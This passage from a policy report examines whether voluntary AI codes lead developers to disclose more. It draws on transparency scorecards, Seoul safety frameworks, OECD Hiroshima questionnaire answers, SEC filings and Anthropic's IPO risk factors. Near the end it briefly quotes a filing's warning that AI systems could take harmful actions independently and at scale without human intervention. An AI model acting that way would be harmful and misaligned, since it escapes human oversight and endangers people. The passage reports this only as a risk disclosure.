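The record is mixed on whether codes produce disclosure sooner than legislation, as their supporters often argue. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 required the government to make emissions reporting compulsory by April 2012 or explain why it had not. The government gave an explanation, then changed its mind within months, and the duty began in 2013. By then investors had been collecting voluntary answers through CDP for about ten years. For payments to doctors, the law was faster. The first full year of data was 2014 for the American register, which is required by law, and 2015 for the voluntary Disclosure UK. The European drug industry also drew up its disclosure rules after Congress had passed the American law, so part of what the code achieved may be due to that law.

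There is better evidence that voluntary codes can serve as drafts for laws. Britain took its emissions rules from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a voluntary standard that most reporting companies already used, and Grewal found that the law covered all of the protocol's elements. International bank regulators similarly drew on the Enhanced Disclosure Task Force's recommendations. A government that legislates after a few years of voluntary reporting knows which questions companies can answer and which ones they interpret differently. Companies also have less reason to complain about the cost of a report they already produce.

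A code that works reasonably well can also make a law seem less urgent. In July 2020, an official review of harm from medicines and surgical mesh recommended that British manufacturers publish their payments to doctors and hospitals. The government held a consultation in 2023, and its *Government response* (2025) reports that 610 of the 666 people and organisations that answered the question (91.6%) supported a legal requirement. About 60 of the answers came from a single email campaign, and people who respond to consultations tend to have strong opinions, but a large majority would still be in favour without those 60 or so answers.

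The government decided in December 2025 to write guidance instead. It argued that guidance would get the information to patients sooner than legislation and a new enforcement system would, and would spare small businesses a burden. It kept the option of a law if companies ignored the guidance. In June 2026, six years after the review, the Patient Safety Commissioner was still looking forward to working on the guidance.

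Disclosure UK does not fully explain why the government avoided a disclosure law. The review's main concern was the lack of a comparable register for makers of medical devices, a gap the drug industry's code had never filled, and a government that wanted less regulation might have avoided a law anyway. But the code made the decision easier to defend, because ministers could point to an industry that was already publishing some information. An AI company that opposes a disclosure law can make the same argument by pointing to the system cards it has published.

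Passing a law doesn't guarantee informative reports either. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission told listed companies that existing law could require them to disclose their risks from climate change. Ceres, a group that organises investors on environmental issues, found that about four in ten of the S&P 500 still didn't mention the subject in their annual filings for 2013. Most of the others wrote brief, general passages with few figures. Many of the same companies were answering CDP's questionnaire in far more detail. Their lawyers had good reason to keep the filings bland, because shareholders can sue over misleading statements in them. Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 is looser still. It requires large companies to publish a yearly statement on what they have done about forced labour in their supply chains, but allows them to state that they have done nothing.

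The British emissions law gives companies much less choice about what to report. They have to publish the year's emissions in tonnes and a ratio of emissions to some measure of their activity. They can choose that measure but have to keep it from one year to the next, and knowingly reporting a false figure is a crime. A law that asked AI developers only to describe how they assess risks would be closer to the modern slavery statement. A law closer to the emissions rules would have to specify which results a developer must publish and require the same ones for the next model.

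## Outside scorecards of what AI developers publish

AI developers don't report their safety tests in a common format, so anyone comparing them has to read and score what each company has published. Several outside groups have done this since 2023. Their scorecards are the most direct evidence on whether companies that sign an AI code disclose more than others, although they weren't designed to answer that question.

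### Sixteen signatories and 30 questions

Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 White House commitments is the most thorough check of any AI code. They turned 30 excerpts from the eight commitments into yes-or-no questions about whether a company had published enough to show that it did what the excerpt described. With 16 signatories, that made 480 answers.

The researchers accepted only material that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. They collected blog posts, research papers, model cards and safety policies, then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. Where a question concerned a particular model, they judged the company on its flagship model.

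Two of the researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 75.6%. That agreement is weaker than it sounds, because slightly more than half of the final answers were yes, and two people guessing in those proportions would agree about half the time. The whole team settled the other 117 answers by discussion. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments, which doesn't specify exactly what a company must publish to show that it is "advancing privacy".

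OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). The average was 53%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%.

These scores are not compliance rates, because only seven of the 30 questions concern the one commitment that promised public reporting. Some points were also easy to get. Four questions concern watermarks and other labels for AI-generated sound and images, and the eight companies that made no models for generating sound or images received all four points automatically, which added 13 percentage points to their scores. All 16 companies got another point for joining a consortium run by the US government's AI safety institute.

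The seven questions on public reporting are the most directly relevant to disclosure. The table shows how many companies earned each point, based on the company-by-company results in a longer version of the study by Wang and colleagues. Apple, which signed in July 2024, appears only in the first column.

| What the company should report | All 16 signatories | Signed July 2023 (7) | Signed September 2023 (8) |
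|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 | 7 | 8 |
| Unsuitable uses | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Limitations | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Suitable uses | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Societal risks such as bias | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Signatories earned 86% of the available points on the first four rows, which mostly cover information for customers about what a model does and how to use it, and 35% on the last three, which concern risk. All seven items come from the same commitment, so the commitment alone can't explain the gap. Commercial incentives are a more likely reason.

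The standard for earning a point was also modest. Adobe earned the capabilities point with a press release about an image generator. Amazon earned the safety evaluations point by reporting that it had tested its model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but it missed the adversarial testing point because it described its methods and not the results.

The overall ranking doesn't reliably show which companies disclosed most. Only Anthropic earned all seven points for public reporting. OpenAI earned five, fewer than IBM or Nvidia, because the researchers found no adequate account of its model's limitations or suitable uses.

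### Why some signatories did better

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading developers, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. About five points of this 33-percentage-point gap come from two of the information-sharing questions, which were scored mainly on Forum membership itself. On the seven public-reporting questions alone, members earned 81% of the available points and the others 54%.

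The July 2023 signatories' lead over the September group is also smaller on public reporting, at 15 points compared with 24 overall.

Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reported safety evaluations. All five signed in July and belong to the Forum. The Forum may have helped, since it publishes technical reports meant partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. But these companies also build some of the most closely watched models, and would have faced questions about safety regardless of what they signed. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the other signatories largely don't develop models.

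The study's main limitation is that nobody scored the same companies before they signed. OpenAI had published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before the commitments existed, so some of its points probably reflect what it was already doing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies signing future commitments publish a report six months later on what they have done, partly to clarify what they changed as a result. Such reports would help, but each company would have to judge what it would have done without the commitments, and it would have an incentive to credit them.

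### Three editions of the transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers companies whether or not they have signed a code, and its three editions allow some comparison over time.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average out of 100 | Highest score | Where the information came from | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers' own search | 100 |
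| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that companies wrote for the index | The same 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven company reports, and the researchers' search for the other six | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

The average rose by 21 points in seven months and then fell by most of that amount. The rise came soon after the White House, Canadian and Hiroshima codes, so its timing is consistent with the idea that codes increase disclosure.

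However, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* also changed how information was gathered. It kept the same 100 questions but asked companies to answer them in reports, which could include information they had never published before. According to Wan and colleagues, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 questions. If each of those answers had earned a point, the reports would account for most of the rise, although the two editions cover different sets of companies.

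The subjects of the new information also suggest that the researchers' request mattered more than the codes. Much of it concerned the people who label training data, the computing power used in training, and the rules for using a model. The White House commitments cover something like the usage rules but don't mention data labelers or computing power. New information made up about half the points of AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, none of which had signed the commitments.

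### Did disclosure really fall in 2025?

The second change, from 58 to 41, is just as hard to attribute to the codes. By December 2025 developers had also signed the Seoul commitments, the Chinese commitments and the EU code, so a simple reading would be that disclosure fell as developers made more commitments. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), repeats the finding that transparency declined in 2025.

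Much of the fall comes from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues deliberately made some questions stricter. In earlier editions a company could earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and these four companies averaged 22. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only five or six points.

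Even that smaller fall reflects several different changes. Mistral dropped by 37 points, from 55 to 18. It wrote its own report in 2024, but the researchers had to write the 2025 one. Its flagship also changed from a model that anyone could download to a closed model. The decline was not uniform, since IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16.

Some companies did become less open in ways that don't depend on the scoring. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 explained how the company detected and punished misuse, but the card for its later model o3 covered this in much less detail. When Meta released Llama 2, it listed the kinds of dangerous request it had considered. It published neither such a list nor a technical report for Llama 4. Both companies had signed the White House and Seoul commitments before these later releases. The commitments didn't prevent the decline in disclosure, though it might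 have been worse without them.

Six companies appear in all three editions. Between 2023 and 2025, the average score of the five that had signed the White House commitments changed by less than half a point. Amazon gained 27 points and Anthropic 10, Google was almost unchanged, and OpenAI lost 13 and Meta 23. The sixth company, AI21 Labs, had not signed and gained 41 points. One company is too few for a control group, and AI21 started from a low score of 25, but the comparison does not support the idea that signing produced steady improvement.

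### The effect of being asked

The evidence is stronger that contact with the researchers increases disclosure. In 2025 the researchers sent each company its provisional scores and invited a reply. Companies clarified or updated an average of 19 answers, and the average score rose by nearly ten points between the first draft and the final version. AI21 Labs gained 19 points at this stage.

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. Some of this gap is selection, since a company willing to write a report is probably more open anyway. Wan and colleagues checked this using six questions that a company could satisfy only by releasing something publicly, such as its code or a log of changes. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points on these questions, and the others averaged 3.5. The first group was therefore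 more open even where writing a report made no difference, but the gap was proportionally much smaller.

Wang and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 White House signatories published nothing adequate about how they protect their models from theft. All 16 had promised to protect their models, but the White House text had not asked them to tell the public how. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that eight of 13 companies described such measures. They credit the change partly to disclosures that companies made for the index, in which several answered researchers' direct questions about how they protect their models.

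The method works only when companies cooperate. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to write a report, compared with only 30% in 2025. That drop is itself a decline in voluntary disclosure, and unlike the average score, it doesn't depend on which questions the researchers asked.

### Signatories and non-signatories on the 2025 index

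The table compares signatories of three codes with other companies, using averages calculated from Wan and colleagues' 2025 scores. Each cell gives the signatories' average first and the other companies' average second. xAI counts as a signatory of the EU code, although it accepted only one chapter.

| Code | Signatories among the 13 companies | Overall score | Share of points on capabilities | Share of points on risks |
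|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 6 | 48 and 35 | 42% and 39% | 50% and 17% |
| Seoul commitments | 8 | 40 and 42 | 38% and 45% | 38% and 24% |
| EU code of practice | 8 | 45 and 34 | 38% and 45% | 40% and 20% |

Companies that signed a code did not consistently get higher overall scores than those that didn't. Signatories of the White House commitments and of the EU code scored higher than other companies, while signatories of the Seoul commitments scored slightly lower. Without IBM, which scored 95, the White House signatories' lead falls from 13 points to four.

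The last two columns show that White House signatories disclosed about as much as other companies on capabilities but far more on risks. The code was meant to increase disclosure of risks, while every developer has a commercial reason to publish information about capabilities. The same pattern appears, less strongly, for the other two codes. Without IBM, the White House signatories' share of the risk points would be 40%, still more than double that of the others.

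This is the best evidence in the scorecards that signatories of a code disclose more about risks, but it has serious weaknesses. It rests on only five questions about risk. A company that already took risk seriously would have been more likely both to sign and to publish. The EU code also came out too late to explain much of its signatories' lead.

The choice of companies to score is another weakness. The researchers contacted at least 12 White House signatories, but six (Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Microsoft, Nvidia and Stability AI) declined or didn't reply and received no score. In the White House study, those six had earned 57% of the points for public reporting, compared with 83% for the six that appear in the index. The index therefore compares the more open half of these signatories with the rest of the industry. Several companies that had not signed, such as Midjourney and Alibaba, also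 declined to write reports, but the researchers scored them anyway because of their importance.

A company's type of customer seems to matter more than whether it signed the White House commitments. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68, and the other nine averaged 29. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, and so asks for more information. Among the four, the two signatories averaged 67 and the two non-signatories 69. Among the other nine, signatories averaged 38 and non-signatories 21, so customer type doesn't fully explain the scores.

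Wan and colleagues judged that the EU code had not yet affected how much companies disclosed, but they found one sign that it had changed what a company wrote. Google added harmful manipulation, which the code lists as a systemic risk, to its safety framework. Rishi Bommasani leads the index, co-wrote the White House study, and was one of the experts who drafted the EU code. The scorecards are therefore less independent of each other, and of the codes, than they look.

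### When two scorecards disagree

The White House study and the 2025 index both assessed whether companies published the results of safety tests. Their results match for only two of the six companies they both cover, Anthropic and OpenAI, which passed both times. Amazon, Google and Meta passed only in the White House study, and IBM passed only on the index.

The companies may have changed in the months between the two scorecards, and the researchers looked at different models, but the scoring criteria also differed. To pass on the index, a company had to test for risks before release and publish the results at release. The White House text sets no date, so a late report could still count. Both standards are reasonable, but a government's conclusion about whether most leading American developers publish their safety tests would depend on which scorecard it used.

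### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because signatories promised a particular document by a particular date. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of who has published one. In March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline, the list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed the following for the 20 signatories.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
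| Framework published (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) |
| Something else published (2) | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| No framework published (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Twelve of the 20 signatories (60 per cent) had produced the framework they promised, if a draft counts. But three of the 12, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the commitments can't have caused those. Of the 17 signatories that had no framework before the summit, nine had since produced one.

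Those nine are better evidence for an effect than anything in the transparency index, because several of them appeared at the deadline. Microsoft published its framework two days before the Paris summit opened, and Amazon and xAI published theirs on the opening day. Ordinary commercial reasons are very unlikely to explain why three companies finished within the same few days. The deadline very probably affected when the frameworks appeared, but it may only have brought forward documents that companies were already writing, perhaps with the coming EU rules in mind.

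The count depends on which signatories are included. The British government was still adding companies to its list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began. Ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework, as had two of the four that joined later.

The White House signatories allow a rough comparison between companies that signed at Seoul and companies that didn't. Ten of the 16 also signed at Seoul, and eight of those ten had a framework on METR's list. None of the other six (Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) is on the list. The comparison overstates the effect of the Seoul commitments, though, because METR built its list around the Seoul signatories, and most of these six had less reason to write a policy on catastrophic risks, since they weren't trying to build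 the most powerful models.

The transparency index covers both Seoul signatories and other companies, and it includes a question about risk thresholds, which the Seoul frameworks are supposed to set. In the 2025 edition, seven of the 13 companies disclosed thresholds that satisfied the researchers. Wan and colleagues name five of the six that did not, including two signatories, Mistral and xAI. If the sixth was also a signatory, five of the eight signatories and two of the five other companies passed. If it was not, six signatories and one other company passed. Signatories did better in either case, which is consistent with METR's list. xAI failed even though METR had counted its draft framework, which shows that a company can publish a framework without adequately disclosing the thresholds it was meant to contain.

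Companies that missed the deadline seem to have faced no formal consequence. Inflection AI, Mistral and Zhipu were among the first to sign, and METR simply lists them as not having published.

### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more recent scorecard that covers some of the same companies. A panel of outside experts grades nine developers from A+ to F. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and most of the grades concern safety practices, but ten of the 37 items in the July 2026 edition fall under information sharing.

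| Company | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Codes signed before July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | B- | White House, Seoul, EU |
| OpenAI | B- | C+ | White House, Seoul, EU |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C | White House, Seoul, EU |
| Meta | D+ | C- | White House, Seoul |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | D- | Seoul |
| Alibaba | D | D- | Chinese commitments |
| xAI | D | D | Seoul, EU (safety chapter) |
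| DeepSeek | D- | F | Chinese commitments |
| Mistral | D- | F | Seoul, EU |

The four White House signatories have the four best grades for information sharing, but Meta's grade is much closer to those below it than to the three above. Signing at Seoul makes no visible difference among the other five companies, which all have a D or a D-. Z.ai, xAI and Mistral signed, and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Meta refused to sign the EU code but did better than Mistral, which accepted all of it and tied for last.

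These grades suggest that the leading American laboratories disclose the most and also tend to sign codes. These few companies could account for much of the apparent effect of signing in the other scorecards. If so, a company outside this group might not be as open after signing a code.

The grades for safety frameworks also give some idea of what happened after the Seoul deadline. Mistral and Z.ai had both published nothing by March 2025. In July 2026, Mistral still had an F and Z.ai had a D-. A letter grade combines whether a framework exists with how good it is, so these grades don't show whether either company eventually kept its promise.

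As with the transparency index, the institute has obtained information by asking companies for it. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the institute's questionnaire for the first time in the winter 2025 edition.

### What the companies reply

One of companies' two main objections to scores like these is that publishing more would be dangerous or would help competitors. Google declined to answer 30 of the transparency index's questions and gave specific reasons for many of them. It argued, for example, that details of its training data would help someone plant harmful material in it, and that the exact amount of computing used could help rivals and attackers reconstruct its methods. Anthropic gave one sentence for 27 questions, calling the information "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive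 advantages and intellectual property". British companies that depart from their corporate governance code have often given similar stock explanations.

The security argument has some force because a full account of how a company guards its models would help a thief, as Wang and colleagues accept. But they found that for each of their questions on the subject, at least one company had published adequate information, so the others could probably disclose more without much risk. Anthropic and Google both cite security as a reason for withholding other information, yet both described their protections against theft well enough to earn the point on the 2025 index. Security is also a weak explanation for why Amazon reported testing its model against attacks but not the results, since a company can publish a failure rate without publishing the attack.

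Other companies that refused to take part in the 2025 index gave reasons unrelated to danger. One said that it didn't consider itself an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency was unsuitable for a company that sells to businesses, and a third that it was too busy. The second reason is odd, because the three highest scores went to companies that sell to businesses.

The other objection is that a company may test its models thoroughly without publishing anything about it. This is a good reason not to treat a low score as evidence of carelessness, especially in the White House study, where companies had mostly promised to do things rather than to write about them. It is a much weaker defence of a company's disclosure, because unpublished tests don't inform the public.

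A stronger version of this objection is that scorers may miss documents that exist. Wang and colleagues complain that companies take pages down or bury them several layers deep in their websites. To measure the problem, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for the same information as their own team for six companies. On average, the agent found relevant material that the team had overlooked on 13 of the 100 questions per company, and missed material that the team had found on eight. It also returned pages that looked relevant but weren't, so people still had to check its results. A difference of a few points between two companies, or between signatories and non-signatories, could easily come from how thoroughly the scorers searched.

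## AI companies' own answers, surveys and securities filings

Outside scorers can miss a document that is hard to find on a company's website. A shared questionnaire avoids this problem because every company answers the same questions in the same place. The OECD has run one since February 2025 for organisations that want to show how they follow the G7's Hiroshima code. It resembles the surveys in which large banks reported on their own disclosures, except that nobody scores the answers.

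### The Hiroshima questionnaire

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first round of answers to the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) questionnaire. The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections. Four cover how an organisation identifies risks, how it manages them and keeps its systems secure, what it publishes about those systems, and how it handles incidents. The other three cover labels for AI-generated content, safety research and benefits to society.

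Many questions ask whether an organisation does something, not what it does or how well that works. For example, one question in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* asks whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks, and offers only "yes" or "no". On privacy, companies tended to answer that they had policies without describing them in any detail.

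Organisations can also choose whether to report on specific models or on their practices as a whole. Of the 24 that had reported by late November 2025, 13 described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one focused on models. A reader who wants to know how a company tested its latest model may therefore find only a general account of its testing.

### Who answered, and who did not

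The OECD lists 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from January to November 2026. Sixteen organisations, probably including Google, reported in both years.

| Company | Report in 2025 | Report in 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably |
| Amazon, AI21 Labs | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Apple, IBM, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, xAI | No | No |

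Seven of the 16 White House signatories have answered the HAIP questionnaire at least once. Meta and Mistral never have, although *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists both among the 17 organisations that helped to shape the questionnaire. No Chinese developers have answered, probably because the rules admit only organisations from countries that belong to certain international bodies or follow the OECD's AI principles.

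The rise from 25 reports to 35 is a poor measure of how many AI developers take part. The respondents include a preparatory school in South Korea and the Paris transport operator, and Cohere is the only well-known model developer among the 19 newcomers of 2026. Ten of the newcomers are French, whereas no French organisation reported in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and the OECD launched a new version of the questionnaire in Paris that May. Japan, which started the Hiroshima process, supplied nine of the 25 reports in the first year. Participation seems to depend a good deal on which government is recruiting, much as companies gave the transparency index more information when its researchers contacted them.

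At the launch, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete the new version. By the end of November, only about 20 of them had a report on the OECD's list. Amazon, Mistral and SoftBank were among those without one. The pledges had no deadline, so these companies may still report. Amazon's first report was also only 13 months old. Anthropic was not on the list of pledges but did report.

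A company that submits a second report is still willing to take part, but it has not necessarily disclosed more. The new version also has different questions for model developers, application developers and users of AI, which makes it harder to compare a company's answers with those it gave in 2025.

### One question, two answers

Answers to the same question can differ greatly. One question is how an organisation tests whether a model is fit to move beyond development. Anthropic's entire answer, in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), is one sentence directing readers to a section of its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices. Anthropic answers most of the other questions the same way.

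In a several-paragraph answer in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI says it worked with more than 100 outside testers before releasing GPT-4o. Between them, the testers spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. Over several months, they had access to versions of the model at different stages of training. OpenAI also names the outside organisations that tested some of its models, including METR, Apollo and the British and American AI safety institutes.

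This is much more specific than Anthropic's answer, and a journalist could check parts of it by contacting the organisations. But it contains no results. It leaves out how often the testers got GPT-4o to misbehave, what OpenAI fixed and what would have made the company delay the release. OpenAI refers readers to the GPT-4o system card for a fuller description of the testing, so on this point the questionnaire only gathered existing information.

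The length of these reports is a poor measure of openness. According to Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026), Anthropic's report was 10 pages long, Google's 28, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60. Yet in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, Anthropic earned all seven points for public reporting, while OpenAI earned five. Anthropic had published the information but didn't repeat it for the OECD.

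Answering with links makes a report less useful, because a company can change the linked pages at any time. Someone who follows the links in Anthropic's 2025 report in 2027 may see what the company publishes then, not what it published in April 2025. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer within the report itself, even if they have to copy text from their own websites.

A link can also obscure whether a company has answered a question. Another question is whether the organisation reports incidents publicly. Anthropic again links to its hub, and the only example in its report is an agreement to share information about threats within the Frontier Model Forum. That information is shared confidentially between companies, so the example doesn't address public reporting.

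The other large developers' answers had similar weaknesses. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations did not clearly distinguish what they were already doing from what they planned to do. They described their safety tests but rarely gave figures such as error rates. The developers under the closest public scrutiny could have given the most detail, but they sometimes gave less than others and relied on documents they had already published.

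### Nobody checks the answers

The OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit. It offers participants official recognition, but warns that this does not endorse their practices or certify that they follow the Hiroshima code. A customer who sees only the recognition could easily assume that someone has checked the company. King and Lenox thought a code could become a smoke screen in this way.

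The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* summarises what 20 organisations wrote about themselves in the first round. An OECD summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, reports that developers of highly capable models had set thresholds at which they would add safeguards, and that few organisations had gone far in marking AI-generated content so that others could identify it. It also found that companies selling to consumers published system cards or similar documents, whereas those selling to businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts, which a study of public documents alone would miss.

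The summary goes further and describes transparency as "becoming a norm, not an exception". Twenty volunteers can't establish that, because the organisations most reluctant to disclose didn't have to answer. The questionnaire can show who was willing to take part, which subjects they covered and how they presented their answers. To find out whether the answers are true, someone would have to compare them with internal records or repeat the tests. When analysts checked banks' self-assessments, they gave full marks for describing main risks to only about half as many banks as had claimed them.

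Participants also resist being compared. Ema and colleagues showed some of them a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025 and met strong objections. The summary reports the same concern, that ranking could penalise honesty and deter companies from taking part. The concern is reasonable while nobody checks the answers, because a company that admitted a weakness could rank below one that hid the same weakness. But without comparison, a company gains little from giving a better answer than its competitors. Checking a random sample of answers before ranking companies would solve much of the problem, though fewer companies might volunteer.

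### Did the questionnaire bring out anything new?

The best evidence comes from Ema and colleagues' interviews with people at 11 of the first 19 participants, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some said they had mostly reorganised information that was already public, while others said they had to collect new internal information and prepare additional documents. The questionnaire probably increased disclosure by the second group, unless those companies were about to publish the same material elsewhere.

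Ema and colleagues kept the answers anonymous, so readers can't tell which companies were in which group. Several Japanese companies said that coordinating their departments was difficult, which suggests that some of the new work was at those companies. The large American developers already had system cards and safety frameworks to draw on. If they were mainly in the first group, the questionnaire added least at the companies whose models carry the greatest risks.

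Some interviewees were writing for governments, others for business customers or the general public. Many valued the exercise because it made their departments talk to one another. One said companies would have a strong reason to take part if shareholders came to value the reports. Few people seem to know the reports well yet. About half of the people in the AI field who answered a survey by Bogen and colleagues had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail.

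Comparing participants with other companies would not measure the effect of the Hiroshima code either. The code had no signatories at adoption, and companies show that they follow it mainly by answering the questionnaire. Participants therefore disclose more than non-participants on the OECD's website by definition. A fair test would be whether participants change what they publish elsewhere, for example by adding results to their system cards after having to answer a question about them.

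### Looking beyond the volunteers

The AI Company Data Initiative, a project of the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, covers 2,972 companies. It can cover so many because researchers collect information from public sources as well as from companies' own survey answers.

Survey answers and policies that researchers find themselves should be analyzed separately. If a company says in a survey that it has a policy on human oversight of AI, it may be disclosing something new, but it may also be exaggerating. If a researcher finds the policy on the company's website, the company had already disclosed it without the survey. A company that gives no answer may have no policy or may have one that it keeps private. An increase in the combined figure could mean that companies published more, that more of them answered the survey, or that researchers searched harder.

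Most of these companies use AI rather than develop advanced models, so even a careful count would mainly describe how employers and service providers manage AI. It would reveal little about whether developers publish the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

### What securities law makes companies say

US securities law, unlike a voluntary code, requires thousands of listed companies to file an annual report, the 10-K, which normally includes a section on the most significant risks to the company or its shares. A company that leaves out something important or makes a false statement can face lawsuits, action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or criminal charges. But each company makes the first judgement about which risks are significant enough to include.

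Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of these reports, from over 7,000 companies, for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". To test the search, they read a random 385 of the roughly 110,000 matches and found only two that were unrelated to AI.

The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk sections rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The next table shows how often companies mentioned AI anywhere in their reports.

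| Year covered | Companies that mentioned AI | Average number of sentences about AI, where mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13% | 5.0 |
| 2021 | 17% | 6.0 |
| 2022 | 19% | 6.3 |
| 2023 | 35% | 7.5 |
| 2024 | 51% | 9.3 |

The sharpest rise in AI risk disclosure came after 2022, when the first AI codes appeared. The codes can't explain much of it, because only a tiny fraction of these companies had signed one. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the SEC's warnings against misleading claims about AI are likelier causes. A finding that signatories wrote more about AI risks in 2024 than in 2022 wouldn't by itself show that the codes worked, since thousands of companies outside the codes also wrote more.

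A company can also write about AI risk without having much to disclose. About 26% of all companies, or roughly three-fifths of those that reported an AI risk, mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business. A bank or a mining company may well face AI-assisted fraud without using much AI itself. It may also have copied a paragraph its lawyers had seen in other companies' reports.

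### How specific were the warnings?

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues closely read the AI risk statements of 50 companies. Ten were the largest American technology companies, 20 came from a random sample, and 20 had mentioned AI for the first time in 2024 in their risk section but not in their business section. Legal risks, such as new regulations and copyright claims, were the most common, followed by the risk of falling behind competitors.

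The study doesn't show how many of the warnings were specific. The researchers found standard, general language in all three groups but had no systematic way to measure it, so the 43% includes both vague and detailed warnings. Meta, for example, stated that "there can be no assurance" that AI would benefit its business. Almost any company could write the same sentence, so readers learn nothing from it about Meta's models.

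The large technology companies tended to blame harms on others, such as people who misuse their models or supply faulty data, and seldom acknowledged that their own decisions in building a model might contribute. None of the 50 companies disclosed anything about dangerous AI capabilities, job losses caused by AI or AI's environmental effects.

The silence on dangerous capabilities is striking because three of the ten technology companies, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, had published safety evaluations of their models by the end of 2024, according to Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments. On this subject, they disclosed more in documents that no American law required at the time than in their legally required reports. The commitments may not have prompted those documents, but investor law did not produce the same information.

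Securities law can miss a serious danger because it protects shareholders. A company's lawyers might conclude that a terrible attack carried out with its model would cost the business little compared with its revenue. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from admitting specific weaknesses, as with climate risks.

### Anthropic's filing to go public

A company must tell investors far more when it first offers its shares to the public. Anthropic filed for its offering on 26 October 2026. The Associated Press counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). SpaceX, which also develops AI, had devoted 38 of the more than 250 pages in its own filing to risk factors.

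Anthropic gave investors some warnings that few companies have ever had to write. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that its models might advance too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

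Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk section of Anthropic's filing at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public. Length is no better a measure of disclosure here than in the Hiroshima reports. The next longest risk section in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, was from the quantum computing company Quantinuum, so long lists of risks may be common among companies with unfamiliar technology.

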